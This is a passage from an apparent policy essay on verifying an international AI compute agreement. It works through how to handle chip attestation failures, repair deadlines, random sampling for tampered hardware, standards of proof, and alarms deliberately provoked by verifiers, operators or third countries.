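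This order also makes the agreement easier to enforce. It may never be possible to prove why a chip failed, but it is fairly easy to prove that an operator didn't report the failure, or that it wiped the memory before copying it. An honest operator can nearly always report a fault and save a file. The agreement can therefore penalize a breach of these duties without proof that the original failure was deliberate. It should make an exception for emergencies, such as a fire that destroys a server and its logs together.

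Repair deadlines are harder to set, because the same delay can hide very different amounts of work. One way is to agree on how much computing may go unconfirmed and divide:

time allowed = unconfirmed computing allowed ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip)

Suppose the parties allow 10^22 operations per incident, a thousandth of the European Union's threshold, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

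| Chips without working monitoring | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 289 days |
| 200 | 35 hours |
| 20,000 | 21 minutes |

The time limit has to run from the last successful check, since nobody knows what the chips did after it. For a single chip, the formula allows more time than anyone needs, and the parties would set a shorter deadline to preserve the evidence. For a whole site, it allows too little time even to find the fault, so large sites would need a second recorder already running when the first fails. A day with neither recorder working would use up about 7% of the threshold, which the parties might accept once but not every month.

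An operator could also split one long outage into twenty short ones, each within the limit. To prevent this, the parties should cap unconfirmed computing per operator per year as well as per incident.

### One failed chip

On the night when 19,999 chips in the example data center pass their check and one fails, the software sends the failed chip a new challenge and gets the same result, a valid signature over one unexpected measurement. It forwards every field of the result to the verifier. Staff take the chip out of its job and copy the failing report and the installed software before touching anything else.

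The next day, a technician finds that the unexpected value belongs to last year's firmware and that a colleague installed the board from old stock. The operator sends the verifier the work order and a camera image of the repair. Thirty hours after the alarm, the chip passes with the approved firmware. It had last passed 24 hours before the alarm, so it did at most 54 hours of unconfirmed work. That is about 8 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The verifier records an operator error and closes the case.

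But if there is no work order and the value matches no known release, the operator can't explain the failure, and it counts toward the 14 unexplained failures that the agreed fault rate allows each year. Both sides seal the chip in a container, each with its own seal, until the next scheduled visit. The joint examination may well fail to find a cause, as the examinations of Google's defective chips often did. The finding is then "cause not established", the unconfirmed work is deducted from the operator's allowance, and nobody is punished.

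A challenge inspection would be out of proportion here unless the examiners found a working block of unknown code. That would prove somebody had altered the chip, and the verifier would have good reason to ask what else the same person could have had access to.

### Two hundred failures in one night

Now suppose that 200 chips in 25 neighboring servers fail together, all with the same unexpected measurement. The operator updated their firmware the day before and blames the update.

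Because the last successful check was 24 hours earlier, only 11 of the 35 hours remain. If a network tap is still recording the servers' traffic, the chips can keep working as long as later reruns can confirm what they did. Otherwise the operator has to switch them off by the deadline.

The operator saves all 200 failing reports, which takes little effort. The verifier then loads the same update on its own chips. If they show the same mismatch, the operator has shown a shared cause, and the 200 failures count as one incident. If they don't, the operator has to show a shared cause some other way, such as a fault in the server that distributed the update. If it can't, all 200 failures count separately against a yearly limit of 14.

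Proving that a bug exists doesn't rule out tampering, since an operator that knew about the bug could have hidden a few altered chips among the faulty ones. Holding back all 200 chips for examination would be expensive, so the verifier picks some at random and lets the operator put the rest back into use with clean firmware. If 10 of the 200 are altered, a sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 97% chance. The operator must not know in advance which chips the verifier will pick, and the examiners must be able to recognize an altered chip.

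Suppose two of the 60 sampled chips have a second mismatch that the update doesn't explain. The cause could be harmless, such as a memory repair like those on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. The maker should be able to confirm or rule out a repair from its records within days.

If both chips instead contain the same unknown code, a bad update is no longer a good explanation. The verifier can then justify a challenge inspection of the workshop that repaired those servers, and of other servers that passed through it. The tampering could be the work of the operator, a bribed technician or a third country. Evidence that the code hid the operator's jobs from the log would point to the operator. Code that only made the chips fail their checks would look more like sabotage.

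The consequence should depend on the cause. If the operator hid its own training runs, the parties could cut its allowance, require independent recorders at every site and, for a large violation, suspend the agreement. If an outsider sabotaged the chips, the operator needs better security and help finding the culprit. If nobody can tell, the unconfirmed computing should still count against the operator's allowance, and the operator should replace the affected machines.

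### When an operator exceeds the agreed rate

An operator with more than 14 unexplained failures in a year has exceeded the agreed rate but hasn't necessarily cheated. If the agreement covered 100 honest sites, each with the 0.8% chance calculated earlier, there would be a 55% chance each year that at least one of them exceeded the rate.

Exceeding the permitted failure rate should therefore change the procedure without counting as a violation. Below the limit, the operator has to report each failure but faces no penalty if it can't explain one. Above it, the operator bears a heavier burden of explanation because too many failures have already gone unexplained. Every new failure could go straight to a joint examination, and the site could have to install a second recorder from a different maker.

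The verifier should also compare the site with others that use the same hardware and firmware. If they have all gone over the limit, the agreed rate was probably too low or an update has made it out of date. If only one site has, moving some of its chips elsewhere can show whether the building is the cause.

The site could return to ordinary treatment after a year of closer monitoring in which its fault rate stayed normal. If it could not, an honest operator that had an unlucky year would face extra inspections permanently, and other operators would have more reason to hide their faults.

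### How much proof a finding needs

Courts often decide civil disputes on what is more likely than not, but they require much stronger evidence for a criminal conviction. An AI agreement could similarly require more proof for harsher consequences. In the earlier illustration, about 61% of double alarms were real when some false alarms shared a cause. That would meet the "more likely than not" standard, but about 39% of such findings would be wrong. Few governments would accept that error rate for a penalty as serious as suspending the agreement.

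A numerical standard has a deeper problem, because the probability that an alarm is real depends on how common the parties think tampering is. The illustration assumed 10 altered chips in 100,000, which made 8% of single alarms real. A more suspicious government might assume 100, which would make 47% of them real with the same check. The two governments would then disagree about what an alarm proved, even though both had calculated correctly.

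Agreeing on kinds of evidence would be more practical. For example, a finding against an operator might require either two contradictory signed records plus saved traffic showing an undeclared job, or altered firmware on several chips plus proof that only the operator's staff had access to them. Chips that fail to report would never be enough by themselves, however many there were, but they could justify more monitoring.

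Under this approach, a cheating operator that was careful to produce only silence and ordinary-looking faults would never face a finding. The agreement would have to deal with that operator through the limits on unconfirmed computing, which apply whether or not anyone proves intent.

Somebody also has to decide whether a fault was tampering or malfunction. If the agreement has only two members, each will be tempted to judge in its own favor. A panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair could at least establish the technical facts, such as which record changed and when. The governments would probably decide the consequences themselves.

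### Alarms that somebody provokes

Every step that gives the verifier more access also gives it a reason to cause alarms. A verifier that wanted to see a particular rack could jam the rack's tamper sensor, corrupt the rack's replies on the network or have its own computer withhold a result, and then ask for a joint examination. If the maker is a company in the verifier's country, that country's government could also press the company to revoke the certificates of the chips the government wanted to see.

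The best protection is to limit what the verifier may see after an alarm. Inspectors who come for a recorder should receive it in a sealed container and should not need to read the contents of the servers around it. The verifier should also have to preserve its own equipment's logs, and the maker should have to give the time and reason for every revocation.

Cankaya proposes a fault limit for both sides' computers. The parties can also extend it to sensors, networks and servers that the verifier controls. If too many alarms come from this equipment, the verifier should have to replace it, and those alarms should stop counting as grounds for access.

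Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. During an inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. An AI agreement could copy this protection for sensitive equipment quite easily. Voting to stop an inspection would be difficult in an agreement with only two members, because the accused would have half the votes.

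Operators can also abuse the procedure. An operator could damage a power supply inside a sealed rack to get permission to open it, then alter the chips during the repair. Staff from both sides should therefore attend any repair that breaks a seal, or it should at least be recorded by a camera the operator doesn't control. An operator could also set off hundreds of harmless alarms to wear out the inspectors or to learn which alarms they ignore. Inspectors would be harder to predict if they chose some alarms at random to examine fully.

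A third country could trigger alarms to make the two parties accuse each other. The best defense is probably to exchange records early. If the operator's and verifier's logs both recorded a strange signal from outside the building, the two sides have evidence of outside interference. They will find it only if they compare their logs before either makes a public accusation.
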